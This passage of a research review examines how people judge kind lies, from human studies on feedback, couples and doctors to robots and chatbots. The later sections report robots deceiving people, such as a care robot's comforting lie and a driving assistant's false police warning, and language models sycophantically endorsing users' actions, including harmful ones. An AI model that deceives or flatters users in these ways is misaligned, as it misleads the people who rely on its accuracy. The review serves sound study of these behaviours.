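The study of the two cooks in section 2 seems to contradict these results. Cantarero and Białek's participants rated the critic who lied only to Amy, who takes criticism badly, as slightly more moral than the critic who was honest with both cooks. That adaptable critic made honesty depend on its consequences, which is what Jensen's participants disliked.

However, Cantarero and Białek's participants knew how each cook took criticism, and they could see that the adaptable critic had lied to the cook whom the truth would hurt more. Like the observers who saw a player commit to helping, they had little reason to fear a harmful lie. The researchers' moral scale also favoured gentleness, as section 2 explained. On the single item about how good the behaviour was, the adaptable critic's score of 4.83 was not reliably different from the honest critic's, which matches the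 tie in the coin game.

Participants also found the adaptable critic's feedback and honesty with both cooks fairly normal, rating them 3.20 and 2.98 on a scale where higher scores meant more surprising. They found praising both cooks clearly more surprising, at 4.27, even though they gave the person who did it the highest moral rating.

Most people still want the honest critic for themselves, as section 3 mentioned. The 584 people in that experiment picked one of the four critics for themselves, for an unspecified person or for someone who takes failure badly:

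| Critic | For themselves | For an unspecified person | For someone who takes failure badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with both cooks | 59% | 64% | 52% |
| Lied to both | 17% | 12% | 22% |
| Lied only to the sensitive cook | 15% | 9% | 19% |
| Lied only to the resilient cook | 10% | 14% | 6% |

In a separate study of 213 people, 70% picked the honest critic for themselves. These figures probably understate how many people want the truth. The adaptable critic would also tell the truth to someone who takes criticism well, so some of the 15% who chose that critic may have expected honesty.

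The researchers found no reliable difference between what people chose for themselves and what they chose for an unspecified person. They had predicted that people would want honesty for themselves and something gentler for others. All of the choices concerned an imaginary dish, and people might choose differently about one they had spent hours cooking.

### Admitting that lying is sometimes right

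Although most people approve of some lies, they can judge a liar more harshly for having said so. Levine and Elizabeth Huppert, her former doctoral student, studied reactions to two speakers who told the same lie, one who had said that lying is always wrong and one who had said that it is sometimes acceptable. Levine told Hidden Brain that the researchers were shocked to find that participants judged the first speaker more moral and were more willing to trust that person, despite the hypocrisy. The result held for anonymous people in the laboratory and for political candidates, and it held even when the participants themselves thought lying was sometimes ethical.

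Levine explains this by a fear of the slippery slope: someone who admits that lying is sometimes right may lie too often and in the wrong situations, while a hypocrite who professes a strict rule may at least break it less. Jensen and colleagues tested a similar idea in their experiment on commitment and found no sign that this fear explained the low ratings of players who looked up the payments. Ratings did depend on whether observers thought the player had taken honesty to heart. A strict statement against lying may likewise persuade people that the speaker cares about honesty, even after the speaker has lied. Both explanations could be right, because hearing someone defend a strict rule is different from watching someone look up payments.

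Huppert's work, as Jensen and colleagues summarise it, found that both ordinary people and political leaders take stricter positions on honesty in public than in private. Speakers seem to know what audiences reward. This could undermine Joe's plan to ask Bob what he wants. Bob may tell a colleague that he always wants the truth, because that is the respectable answer, and admit only in an anonymous survey that he would like some comfort after his last talk.

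Levine suggests that parents, managers and politicians take a middle course by saying that honesty is important but sometimes conflicts with other values, such as kindness. She thinks many people already believe this, but she hasn't tested whether audiences would trust a speaker who said it.

### Different answers in different countries

Much of this evidence comes from the United States, and people elsewhere may accept different lies. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which Chinese adults were more accepting than Americans or Canadians of lies told out of modesty or in raising children. Chinese children were more accepting than Canadian children of lies that played down their own achievements or protected the group. Cantarero and colleagues mention early findings that people in individualistic cultures may prefer the blunt truth to a kind lie more strongly than people elsewhere.

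Jensen and her co-authors suggest that people in cultures that value relationships more may also have less admiration for those who don't check how the truth will affect somebody, since checking could look considerate there instead of suspicious. None of their experiments compared countries, so this is a guess.

The biggest differences may be over who gets to decide. In the 1990s, doctors in China gave far more weight to a family's wishes than American doctors did, especially over whether to tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis. A family that asks a doctor to preserve a patient's hope may agree with Levine's participants that the truth would be painful and useless. But her participants said what they would want for themselves, and the patient may never get to say what they want.

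## Feedback, close relationships and medicine

In the games and vignettes, participants judged strangers or imagined acquaintances they would never have to deal with again. Couples, colleagues and patients usually have to keep dealing with the person who lied to them, and they may have a marriage or a medical decision at stake. Researchers can't ethically pick people at random to be lied to about such things. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparing more honest conversations with less honest ones, or from people's reports of their own lies.

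### Honesty goes better than people expect

Joe lies because he expects the truth to crush Bob. In *You can handle the truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) tested whether people are right to expect honesty to go badly. For three days, they randomly assigned participants to be completely honest, kind, or just conscious of how they communicated in every conversation. The third group was a control, since watching one's words might itself change how conversations go.

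People who predicted the results expected honesty to make them less happy than kindness or awareness would, and to strain their relationships. The honest participants enjoyed the three days more, felt more connected to others and reported less damage to their relationships than people had predicted. People did not make the same mistake about kindness and awareness, so pessimism about following instructions for three days doesn't fully explain the error.

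Levine and Cohen also ran two laboratory experiments on people who were close to each other. Participants honestly answered personal and potentially difficult questions in one, and gave honest negative feedback in the other. According to Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)*, speakers enjoyed being honest far more than they expected, and listeners reacted less negatively than expected.

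These results compare the effects of honesty with what people expected, not with the effects of a kind lie. Joe's honesty might hurt Bob half as much as Joe fears, but Bob might still have had a nicer afternoon with false praise. The researchers also didn't tell the kind group to lie, so people in it could have spent the three days telling gentle truths, which observers in section 2 admired most.

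The three-day experiment also relied on speakers' own accounts, and a speaker can easily fail to notice that he has hurt someone. The laboratory experiments are better evidence on this point because they include the listeners' reactions. But those listeners were close to the speaker and could interpret the criticism in light of their long history, whereas Bob may know Joe only from work.

Levine's dissertation, *Navigating the Tension Between Benevolence and Honesty* (2016), suggests how these findings might fit with those from the money games. She concludes that kindness matters more when people judge and trust each other, while honesty seems to matter more for finding personal meaning. Joe might therefore find an honest talk with Bob more worthwhile than he expects, even if their colleagues would have liked him better had he lied.

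Pity makes people more likely to give false praise. Cantarero and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants evaluated a badly written essay. Those who learned that the writer had recently gone through a difficult time were more likely to inflate their feedback. Levine's survey participants also accepted lies to emotionally fragile people (section 5). But a writer can usually revise an essay, so honest criticism would have been useful in this case.

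### Asking a partner to change

In *Expressed and Perceived Honesty Benefits Relationships Even When Couples Are Not Accurate*, Le, Chee and colleagues (2025) studied 214 couples who had been together an average of 15 years. Each person first described, in confidence, two things they wanted their partner to change. The researchers picked the one the person was willing to discuss but most uncomfortable raising.

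In the laboratory, the speaker reread that description and then told the partner as much of it as they liked. The conversation lasted six minutes, and the partners later swapped roles. Afterwards, speakers rated how honest they had been, and recipients rated how honest the speaker had seemed. Trained observers also rated the speaker's honesty by comparing a video of the conversation with the private description. Their rating is the best check on whether a speaker held back, because the observers knew what the speaker had wanted to say.

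Both partners were in a worse mood after these conversations than after an earlier chat about their day. But recipients tended to feel better when the speaker was more honest, at least by some of the measures. The table gives the average change in a recipient's own answers, straight after the conversation, for each extra point of honesty on a seven-point scale:

| Recipient's answer | Honesty as the recipient saw it | Honesty as the speaker saw it | Honesty as observers saw it |
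|---|---|---|---|
| Mood (1 to 5) | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 (not reliable) |
| Satisfaction with the relationship (1 to 7) | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.03 (not reliable) |
| Motivation to change (1 to 7) | 0.54 | 0.16 (borderline) | 0.09 (not reliable) |

The largest figures are in the first column, where the same person rated both the speaker's honesty and their own feelings within a few minutes. Someone pleased with their partner may rate everything about that partner highly. The observers' ratings avoid this problem, and they were not reliably linked to what recipients said they felt. Observers thought, however, that recipients of more honest requests looked slightly happier and more satisfied.

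Three months later, recipients were more satisfied with the relationship when observers had rated the speaker as more honest, by about a quarter of a standard deviation for each extra point of honesty. This is the study's best evidence that recipients benefit from honesty, though the observers' ratings predicted no other later outcome. Speakers who had thought themselves more honest saw more change in their partners, but the partners did not report having changed more.

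Le and colleagues had expected couples to do best when the recipient correctly recognised the speaker's honesty. To test this, they fitted an equation of the form

outcome = *b*₀ + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*R* + *b*₃*S*² + *b*₄*SR* + *b*₅*R*²

where *S* is the speaker's rating of their own honesty and *R* is the recipient's rating of it, both measured from the same midpoint. When the two ratings differ by equal amounts in opposite directions, *R* = −*S*, and the last three terms add up to (*b*₃ − *b*₄ + *b*₅)*S*². If accuracy helps, the sum in brackets should be negative, so that the outcome gets worse as the ratings move apart. For recipients' satisfaction, it was 0.245 + 0.083 + 0.122 = 0.45, which is positive.

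That figure means the study found no benefit from judging a partner's openness accurately. It isn't evidence that misjudging a partner is good for a relationship, though, because most ratings were close to the top of the scale and large disagreements must have been rare. Recipients who thought their partner was being open tended to be more content, whether or not the partner agreed. An undiscovered kind lie could therefore leave its recipient content, at least for a while. But nobody told the recipients what their partners had held back, so the study can't show how they would have felt on finding out.

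The study also had few lies to examine. On average, speakers rated their own honesty at 6.58 out of 7, while recipients rated it at 6.27 and observers at 6.23. The study therefore mostly compared very honest people with slightly less honest ones. The couples had volunteered to discuss a complaint on camera, and people who couldn't bear such a conversation probably stayed away.

Le and colleagues did not assign anyone to be honest, so happier couples may simply find honesty easier. Most of the results held after they adjusted for each person's earlier satisfaction. However, the recipient's earlier satisfaction could explain many of the benefits that speakers seemed to get from being seen as honest.

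These findings are consistent with the money games, because speakers in this study raised a problem that their partner could do something about, which is closer to the kind truth in section 2 than to the selfish one. The benefits of honesty did not vary consistently with how kind or blunt observers rated the speaker, although volunteers on camera were unlikely to be very harsh.

### How liars and their partners see the same lie

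In *Everyday Lies in Close and Casual Relationships*, DePaulo and Kashy analysed the diaries from section 1 and found that participants told fewer lies per conversation to people they felt closer to, and felt more uncomfortable when they did lie to them. They told friends more altruistic lies than self-serving ones, while the reverse was true for acquaintances.

These labels rest on the liars' own descriptions. In a 2004 paper on altruistic lies between romantic partners, quoted by Guthrie and Kunkel (2013), Kaplar and Gordon gave reasons to be cautious about such descriptions. Liars may not know their real motives, or may claim a kind motive to justify themselves or make a good impression. Even when a liar sincerely claims to have acted for the partner's good, the partner "may construe things differently."

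Suppose Joe praises a dinner that his partner Bob cooked badly. Joe later remembers wanting to protect Bob's feelings. Bob, on finding out, may remember that Joe was tired and wanted to avoid an argument. Both could be right, since one lie can have two motives. Bob knows Joe's character well, but unlike recipients in the money games, he can't look up what Joe gained from the lie.

In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, Curtis, Hart and colleagues (2014) surveyed men and women about white lies and other benevolent deception in their romantic relationships. Respondents were more tolerant of telling such lies to a partner than of being told them, which supports Bok's remark that liars don't want others to deceive them.

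The survey by Curtis and colleagues seems to conflict with the agreement between liars and recipients in section 5, but Levine's participants knew that the truth was useless. A question about benevolent lies in general doesn't specify whether the truth would be useful, so people may imagine useful truths when they think about lies told to them and useless ones when they think about lies they tell. The survey also asked about attitudes, so it can't show how angry anyone would be about a particular lie.

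Couples may benefit from some lies they never discover. Kaplar's dissertation, *Lying Happily Ever After* (2006), proposes that small altruistic lies protect couples from hurtful but minor information. Other research had linked satisfaction with a relationship to flattering illusions about it, such as believing that one's own marriage is less likely than others to end in divorce. That link doesn't show that the illusions make people satisfied, because people in good relationships have reason to be optimistic.

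A lie can also harm the liar without the recipient knowing. *Deception is associated with reduced social connection*, a 2023 set of studies, found that people who deceived others felt less connected to them, even when nobody caught the lie. The finding concerns deception in general, and people who lie out of affection may feel differently. Still, DePaulo and Kashy's participants were uneasy about lying to people they were close to.

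Le and Chopik, in *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society*, review this research and mostly favor honesty. They argue that even well-meant dishonesty conflicts with what people say they want from a partner. They make an exception for truths that cause unnecessary harm, such as telling people that you dislike their gift or that their cooking is bad. Cooking is a doubtful example, since most of Cantarero and Białek's participants wanted an honest critic for their own dish. Criticism can help a bad cook improve, though a guest who gives it during the meal may only spoil the evening.

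How recipients react to real lies is hard to study because they discover so few of them. Le and Chopik cite a study in which clinicians noticed only 9% of the lies that their clients told them. Many of those lies must have protected the client who told them, but the finding suggests that even a trained and attentive listener can miss a lot. The lies that recipients do discover may also be unusual, because people are probably more likely to notice lies that are clumsy, often repeated or about something important.

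### What doctors say about a prognosis

Iezzoni and colleagues (2012) surveyed American doctors about their honesty with patients. According to Levine and Schweitzer, over 55% said they had described a prognosis (the expected course of an illness) more positively than the facts warranted, and over 10% said they had told a patient something false.

The larger figure includes behaviour that may not count as lying. A doctor who talks mainly about the one patient in five who recovers may be paltering, which means misleading with true statements. The smaller figure covers false statements, whether or not they were kind. Le and Chopik point out that doctors may also avoid the truth because they fear looking incompetent, for instance after a mistake.

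Both figures are shares of doctors, so a doctor who softened one prognosis counts the same as one who does it every week. The true shares may be higher, because the figures depend on doctors admitting to something their profession disapproves of.

Most patients say they want the truth. Chicago Booth reports that both doctors and patients think honesty is best, and that most people want a doctor to break the news of cancer gently but frankly. Le and Chopik find little evidence for the common fear that the truth will harm patients. They say the limited research links openness to more trust and better relations between patients, relatives and staff, but the study they cite for this is from 1994.

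This preference fits the pattern in section 5. A prognosis can affect whether a patient accepts another round of treatment, when they stop work and whom they visit, so the truth is useful even though it is painful. It becomes less useful as death approaches and fewer decisions remain, and most of Levine's participants accepted lying to someone close to death. But a doctor may not know which decisions a patient still wants to make, since a dying patient who can't change the course of the illness may still want to mend a quarrel with a brother.

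Not every patient wants to be told the news directly. Le and Chopik write that North Americans want honesty from their doctors so that they can make their own decisions, while both doctors and patients in China prefer to give the family a leading role. This partly answers the worry at the end of section 5 that families override patients' wishes, since many of those patients may agree with their families. But a preference that is common in a country is weak evidence of what a particular patient wants.

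Patients with dementia are harder to consult. Some caregivers think it is acceptable to go along with a patient's mistaken beliefs, or to tell small lies, when the truth would only confuse or upset the patient. Le and Chopik mention some evidence that such lies reduce symptoms and the use of physical restraints, but they consider it too weak to show that the benefits outweigh the harms. We can learn about distress from this research, but very little about trust, because a patient who can't remember a lie may never discover it.

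### A comforting lie or silence

Joe could also say nothing. Many people think withholding the truth is more honest than stating a falsehood, and a doctor who avoids discussing a prognosis has told no lie. *The Surprising Costs of Silence* (2018), by Levine, Joanna Hart and colleagues, compared how speakers and recipients view silence and lying. According to Chicago Booth, speakers often think it best to say nothing when the truth would hurt, which spares them the guilt of lying, while recipients prefer the comforting lie.

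Recipients have a practical reason for this preference. A colleague who asks about his suit and gets no answer may spend the whole presentation worrying about it. A patient may be disturbed when a doctor avoids discussing survival, whereas a hopeful prognosis offers some comfort even if it is false. Speakers seem to give more weight to their own part in the deception, while recipients give more weight to what it does for them.

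This preference concerns only a choice between a lie and silence. Patients who prefer false hope to no information may still prefer a gentle truth to both, as most people do when a doctor has to tell them about cancer. Silence causes anxiety only if the recipient notices it. If Bob hasn't asked about his talk, he may not notice that Joe never mentioned it.

A false prognosis can also do damage later. The patient may get worse, realise what the doctor knew and stop believing what the doctor says about pain relief. A doctor who has said nothing can still tell the truth next week without taking anything back. People who compare lying with saying nothing in advance may see the immediate comfort more clearly than the later harm, especially if nobody asks them to imagine discovering the lie.

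Saying something true and helpful is often better than either. Levine told Hidden Brain about a medical scan during which the technician went quiet. She suggests that the technician could have said that one kidney didn't look as expected, but that a trusted physician would interpret the scan and explain the next steps. This would have given the patient something to think about other than the silence. It isn't always possible, since a technician may not have permission to discuss results or may be wrong about them.

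Feedback leaves more room for harmless omissions. Schweitzer advises managers to focus on specific problems that an employee can fix and to skip those the employee can't control. Joe could tell Bob to cut ten slides and start with the results, without mentioning that Bob's voice is dull. Bob would get enough honest criticism that Joe's silence about his voice wouldn't seem suspicious. The omission would hurt Bob only if training could have improved his voice, so Joe still has to judge what Bob can change.

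Le and Chopik recommend that doctors ask patients directly how much they want to know. Patients can then choose in advance not to be told, which removes much of the anxiety of wondering what the doctor is hiding. But a patient who says "I'd rather not hear the numbers" has agreed only that the doctor may withhold them. The doctor would need a further reason to think the patient also wants to hear false numbers.

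## Scenario studies of robots and chatbots that lie kindly

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave each of 498 people one of three short stories about a robot deceiving someone and asked them to judge the deception. In one story, a care robot told a dementia patient a comforting lie.

In the first scenario, a robot helps care for Maria, an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease. Maria asks when her husband, Steven, will be home. Steven died about three years ago, but her illness keeps her from remembering it. The robot tells her that he will be home soon.

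In the second story, a guest named Alex rents a holiday house that a robot cleans. Alex doesn't know that the robot is also filming. In the third, a robot in a home goods store helps a worker named Anita carry a couch and says that it will be sore tomorrow, although it can't feel anything. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to take its place.

| | Late husband | Secret filming | Feigned pain |
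|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval (−100 to +100) | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Gave one of the common justifications | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Said nothing could justify it | 6% | 36% | 23% |
| Said nobody but the robot had deceived anyone | 79% | 20% | 75% |

On average, respondents approved only of the lie to Maria. The sampling error is about nine points either way, so the average was clearly positive, but individual ratings varied widely (the standard deviation was 59.4) and many people must have disapproved. Respondents thought the lie to Maria was about as deceptive as the feigned pain, so they approved of it even though they recognized the deception. The observers in section 2 likewise noticed a kind lie and still thought well of the liar.

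When the researchers asked how people would justify the lie to Maria, 64 respondents mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings. One called lying "the least bad option." Because respondents were asked for a justification, some may have given one they didn't fully accept. But they gave far fewer defences of the secret filming when asked the same question, mostly that the robot might be guarding against robberies or checking its own cleaning.

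The story also makes the lie easy to accept. In it, the truth may bring back painful memories, Maria will probably ask again if the robot ignores her, and the robot can't consult her doctor every time. Maria is confused and can do nothing with the truth, so her case meets several of Levine's standards from section 5. The story doesn't mention alternatives to lying or staying silent, such as asking Maria to talk about Steven. Specialists are less sure than the respondents. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) discusses techniques that human caregivers use and reaches no clear consensus on whether they are acceptable, effective or ethical.

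Rosero and her colleagues did not include a story in which a human caregiver tells Maria the same thing, so we can't tell whether people judge the robot more or less harshly than they would a person. The three stories also differ in more than the type of deception. The filming invades Alex's privacy, and the feigned pain leaves another worker carrying the couch.

### What the patient would say

All 498 respondents were observers imagining someone else's illness. None was in Maria's position. A patient with late-stage Alzheimer's might not be able to judge the lie, but people in the early stages could say what they would want later.

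Reviewers have struggled to establish even whether robots deceive patients with dementia. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) looks through earlier studies for signs of deception in how patients perceived and responded to robots, but it can use only the details those studies reported.

*Designing Ethical Social Robots* reports a study in which older adults used a robot with mildly emotional behaviour and later said whether they had found it emotionally deceptive. Only 21% said yes. All of them had medium or high attachment scores, so recognising the pretence evidently hadn't prevented attachment. They may also have minded the pretence more because they were attached. Seeming to have feelings is a much weaker deception than telling a widow that her dead husband is on his way.

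### The same lie from a person and a machine

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, come closer to a direct comparison. They asked 147 people to imagine a two-member rescue team searching a damaged building after an earthquake. One group imagined misleading a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled a human, and a third imagined misleading a robot. Everyone considered three cases:

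- One team member falsely reports that an area is clear, so that the other will search elsewhere.
- One falsely says that a door is blocked, because this explains a strange route more quickly than listing every pile of rubble.
- One blocks the other's path, forcing them to open a door that the first has no key for.

These deceptions are meant to help the team. The person deceived benefits only by sharing the team's goal, and in the last case has to take a longer route. The deceptions are therefore less clearly prosocial than the lie to Maria. The last one also involves no false statement.

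People were split for and against misleading a human, and the split was "almost identical" whether the deceiver was a human or a robot. Approval of misleading a robot was about ten percentage points higher across the cases. People were also fairly receptive to the false explanation about the door, but once they learned that the teammate would probably find out, they approved only if the teammate was a robot. Apparently, some people who accept a convenient lie expect a human recipient to object to it.

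The near-identical answers are weak evidence that people apply one standard to humans and machines. With about 50 people in each group, a difference of up to about 20 points on any single question could have gone unnoticed. In addition, one group imagined telling the lie themselves, while the other watched a robot tell it. People may excuse their own lies more readily than a stranger's, in which case equal ratings would mean that they judged the robot more leniently than they would have judged another person.

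A later book from Kambhampati's research group, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), says ordinary users are open to such lies when the lies are guaranteed to help the team. A real robot can't give that guarantee, because a sensor may be faulty or the robot may have overlooked something. The book warns that people could be much more critical of a robot that chose to lie than of one that made an honest mistake.

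Kneer (2021) compared human and robot speakers more directly, but with lies that weren't meant to help anyone. Participants judged whether the speaker had lied, had intended to deceive and deserved blame, and their answers were about the same for the robot and the human. People can therefore apply the idea of lying to a machine, but Kneer's experiment doesn't show whether they would give a machine as much credit for a kind motive as they would give a human.

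A search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that attributed the same well-meant lie to both a human and an AI speaker, and none that told participants a chatbot had lied to them for their own good. Such experiments may exist, but for now there is little evidence on whether people judge humans and AI by the same standard.

### When the robot has lied to you

Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an older study in which a robot deceived people directly. A humanoid robot called Robovie gave 40 students a false count of the items they had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% said it was at least somewhat morally accountable. Although Robovie's lie helped nobody, the students' anger shows that people can resent a machine.

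Nanowerk (2023) reports an experiment in which Kantwon Rogers and Reiden Webber tested a lie with a kinder purpose. In a driving simulation, 341 people online and 20 in person had to rush a friend to hospital. A robotic assistant warned them of police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival they learned there had been no police. The assistant then gave one of several replies, including a plain "I'm sorry", an apology that admitted the deception, and an apology explaining that it had expected them to drive recklessly.

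None of the apologies fully restored trust. The plain "I'm sorry", which didn't admit to a lie, worked best. Of the apologies that did admit to one, the one with an explanation worked best. This is compatible with the weak effect of human liars' explanations in section 4, since an explanation can be the best way to admit a lie and still leave much of the damage to trust.

The plain apology may have worked because people thought the false warning was a malfunction. People are used to machines making errors and may not suspect one of lying unless somebody tells them. A designer who relied on this would be repairing trust by hiding the lie, and users who later learned the truth would have to forgive both the lie and its concealment.

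Rogers says that all of the team's earlier work found that people lose trust in robots that lied to them, even for their benefit. This can be consistent with the money games, in which participants trusted a kind liar more than a selfish truth-teller, because a person can trust a robot less than before and still prefer it to a selfish one. The driving task also depended on accurate information, like Rely-or-Verify in section 3, where people relied more on a truth-teller. Rogers and Webber didn't have a human passenger give the same false warning, so the loss of trust may have little to do with the liar being a machine. Rogers later explored how people's expectations and the robot's design and presence affect their reactions in *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* (2024).

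Denying the deception seems riskier than apologising for it, at least when the robot appears to have acted in bad faith. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had a robot break a promise to 82 people during a competitive game. The robot seemed to lack either skill or integrity, and it then either apologised or denied responsibility. Participants were most likely to retaliate when it seemed to lack integrity and denied responsibility.

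Most other research on repairing trust concerns robots that make mistakes. According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), this research favours explanations, apologies and promises to improve. Esterwood and Robert's study of 400 people, *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023), found that how well these repairs worked depended partly on how much of a mind people saw in the robot. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes another of their experiments, in which the robot repeatedly broke people's trust. No strategy fully repaired trust in the robot's integrity, and trust never returned to its original level.

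According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as violations accumulate, and a robot that promises to improve and then fails loses more trust than one that used a simpler attempt to repair trust. A chatbot that apologises to Bob for overpraising his slides might therefore do better not to promise to be frank if it is likely to overpraise the next set.

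People can also enjoy a deception but trust the deceiver less. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared a robot arm that simply handed over a cone with one that teasingly delayed, as Turkish ice cream sellers do. Participants found the teasing robot more fun and slightly more competent, but less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. In the money games, by contrast, a kind lie made the liar seem kinder, though those lies earned the recipient a dollar and the teasing offered only amusement.

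### What ChatGPT users call deception

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, studied people's real experiences with a chatbot by surveying 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States and interviewing 12 of them. The researchers use "banal" deception to mean output that leaves people with false beliefs even though the system does not intend to mislead them. This covers far more than lying as the earlier experiments defined it.

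Choosing from the researchers' list of types of deception, 54% of respondents said they had encountered oversimplified answers, 47% outdated information, 40% factual inaccuracies, 27% misleading implications and 16% fabricated stories. The list didn't include false praise or comfort, so the survey can't show how often users notice kind lies or whether they mind them.

After such experiences, 54% of respondents kept using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Over 60% still rated it as worth chatting with. These figures don't measure how common deception is, because the researchers recruited only people who said they had encountered it. They may also overstate how forgiving users are, because anyone who had stopped using ChatGPT more than six months earlier was not eligible.

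The interviews show why a user might keep using ChatGPT after it has misled them. Eight of the 12 people interviewed had cut back on using it for the kind of task where it had misled them, while three carried on as before because they used it for simple tasks where errors were easy to spot. Four said their trust had fallen. A few trusted it more than they had at first, because they had come to see what it was good for. One person who hadn't expected it to be entirely right wasn't much troubled by its errors.

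This trust differs from the trust Bob might lose in Joe. The interviewees judged ChatGPT task by task, much as they might judge a tool, and several trusted it more with language than with politics. Someone who catches a colleague in a lie may start to doubt everything he says. But nine of the 12 interviewees said that ChatGPT didn't deceive on purpose, and one said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence."

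The researchers did the interviews in January and February 2024, when chatbots were much less capable than they are now. Users may be less likely to blame a false answer on incompetence when the system can clearly work out the right one.

### Whether a machine can mean well

Suppose Bob pastes his slides into a chatbot, which calls them excellent, and he later learns they were poor. Whether he reacts as he would to Joe may depend partly on whether he thinks a chatbot can mean well. People gave human liars credit for good intentions in the money games, but they could not give that credit to a machine if they thought it was incapable of intending anything.

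Many of the people who read about Maria readily described the robot's purpose. One wrote that it had "spared Maria from unnecessary pain." Only 14 of the 169 mentioned its programming or an inability to deceive. But people can describe what a machine is for without believing that it cares, as when someone says a thermostat keeps the baby warm. Rosero and colleagues did not ask whether respondents thought the robot felt concern for Maria.

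PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* covers a study in which a warmer style did not by itself make people think a chatbot had more moral emotion. Their judgments depended more on whether its tone matched its moral choices. So Bob may not take warm praise as a sign of concern for him, especially if the chatbot shows no interest in whether his talk succeeds.

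Bob may also suspect the company that made the chatbot. Half of the respondents in Zhan and colleagues' study held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible for its misleading answers, while 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed users. In the story about secret filming, 111 of 161 respondents said the owner or manager of the house had also been deceptive. Only 36 people blamed a programmer or developer for the lie to Maria. Perhaps people look for a human to blame mainly when a human stands to gain, and the owner or manager more obviously gains from a secret film than a programmer does from Maria's comfort.

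A chatbot company could benefit from false praise if it keeps Bob coming back, and flattery by deployed chatbots has made this worry more familiar. People in the section 3 studies could see exactly what everyone had gained from a kind lie, and they still trusted liars who profited from it. Bob, however, can't see what the company gains from his good mood.

*Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people reject free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. Earlier research found that people also turn down free money from other people because they imagine hidden costs, so this suspicion isn't limited to machines.

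Scientific American describes a game in which a bot that was open about being a bot got less cooperation than a human player, even though its strategy was clearly better for both sides. Telling players that people do better when they treat the bot as a human made no difference. If people have the same bias against bots when they judge kind lies, a chatbot could get less credit than Joe even when Bob can see that the lie helped him.

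Finally, Bob may not think that the chatbot lied at all, because he can't tell whether it meant to mislead him. A written story can include facts that suggest this intention, as when Rosero and her colleagues told respondents that the robot knew Steven was dead. A chatbot user has only the false answer, which could come from a design that favours pleasing people, poor judgment about slides or a misreading of the file. This may help explain why Kneer's participants readily said that a robot had lied, while most of Zhan's interviewees said that ChatGPT had not.

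If Bob thinks the praise was a mistake, he may blame the chatbot less than he would blame Joe, and go back to it once a better version comes out. If he thinks it was flattery, a more capable version won't reassure him, because better judgment of slides doesn't help him if the chatbot won't report what it finds. In both cases he has good reason to get a second opinion before his next talk.

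## Users' behaviour with flattering chatbots

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If this tendency leads a chatbot to call Bob's weak slides excellent, the praise may sound to him just like Joe's false praise.

Someone who praises a friend to spare his feelings is trying to help him, whereas a chatbot may have no intention to help or mislead anyone. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If people rate agreement highly, training makes chatbots agree more often, whether or not this helps users.

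Bob also usually doesn't find out that the praise was unearned. If he clicks a thumbs-up button, he is rating what he takes to be sincere praise.

### How often chatbots side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 everyday requests for advice, the models endorsed the action 48% more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or irresponsible behaviour.

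The third dataset came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Because of how the posts were chosen, the human rate was necessarily 0%.

The article reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean percentage points, since 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47, and the article labels each model by its difference from the human rate. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the everyday requests. These rates exclude answers that took no explicit position, which made up more than two-thirds of a typical model's answers to the everyday requests.

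These tests ran between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, so the models are now old. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. They wrote messages about 30 decisions, such as how much to invest or to share with a stranger. They wrote two versions of each message, with the user leaning in opposite directions, and counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply.

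Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no trend in this imbalance since 2024. They measured how one-sided the replies were, but not whether the replies contained anything false. A chatbot that lists only the true arguments on the user's side is closer to paltering than to lying.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that models were more sycophantic about hobbies and relationships than about medical topics. They were also more sycophantic when users sounded more certain, and when users wrote "I believe" instead of attributing the belief to somebody else. Bob might therefore get a franker answer if he didn't begin by saying he was convinced his slides were good.

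### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and her co-authors then ran three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants in all, on how sycophancy affects people. In the first two (Studies 2a and 2b), participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong.

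In Study 3, 800 people each discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The agreeable version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did.

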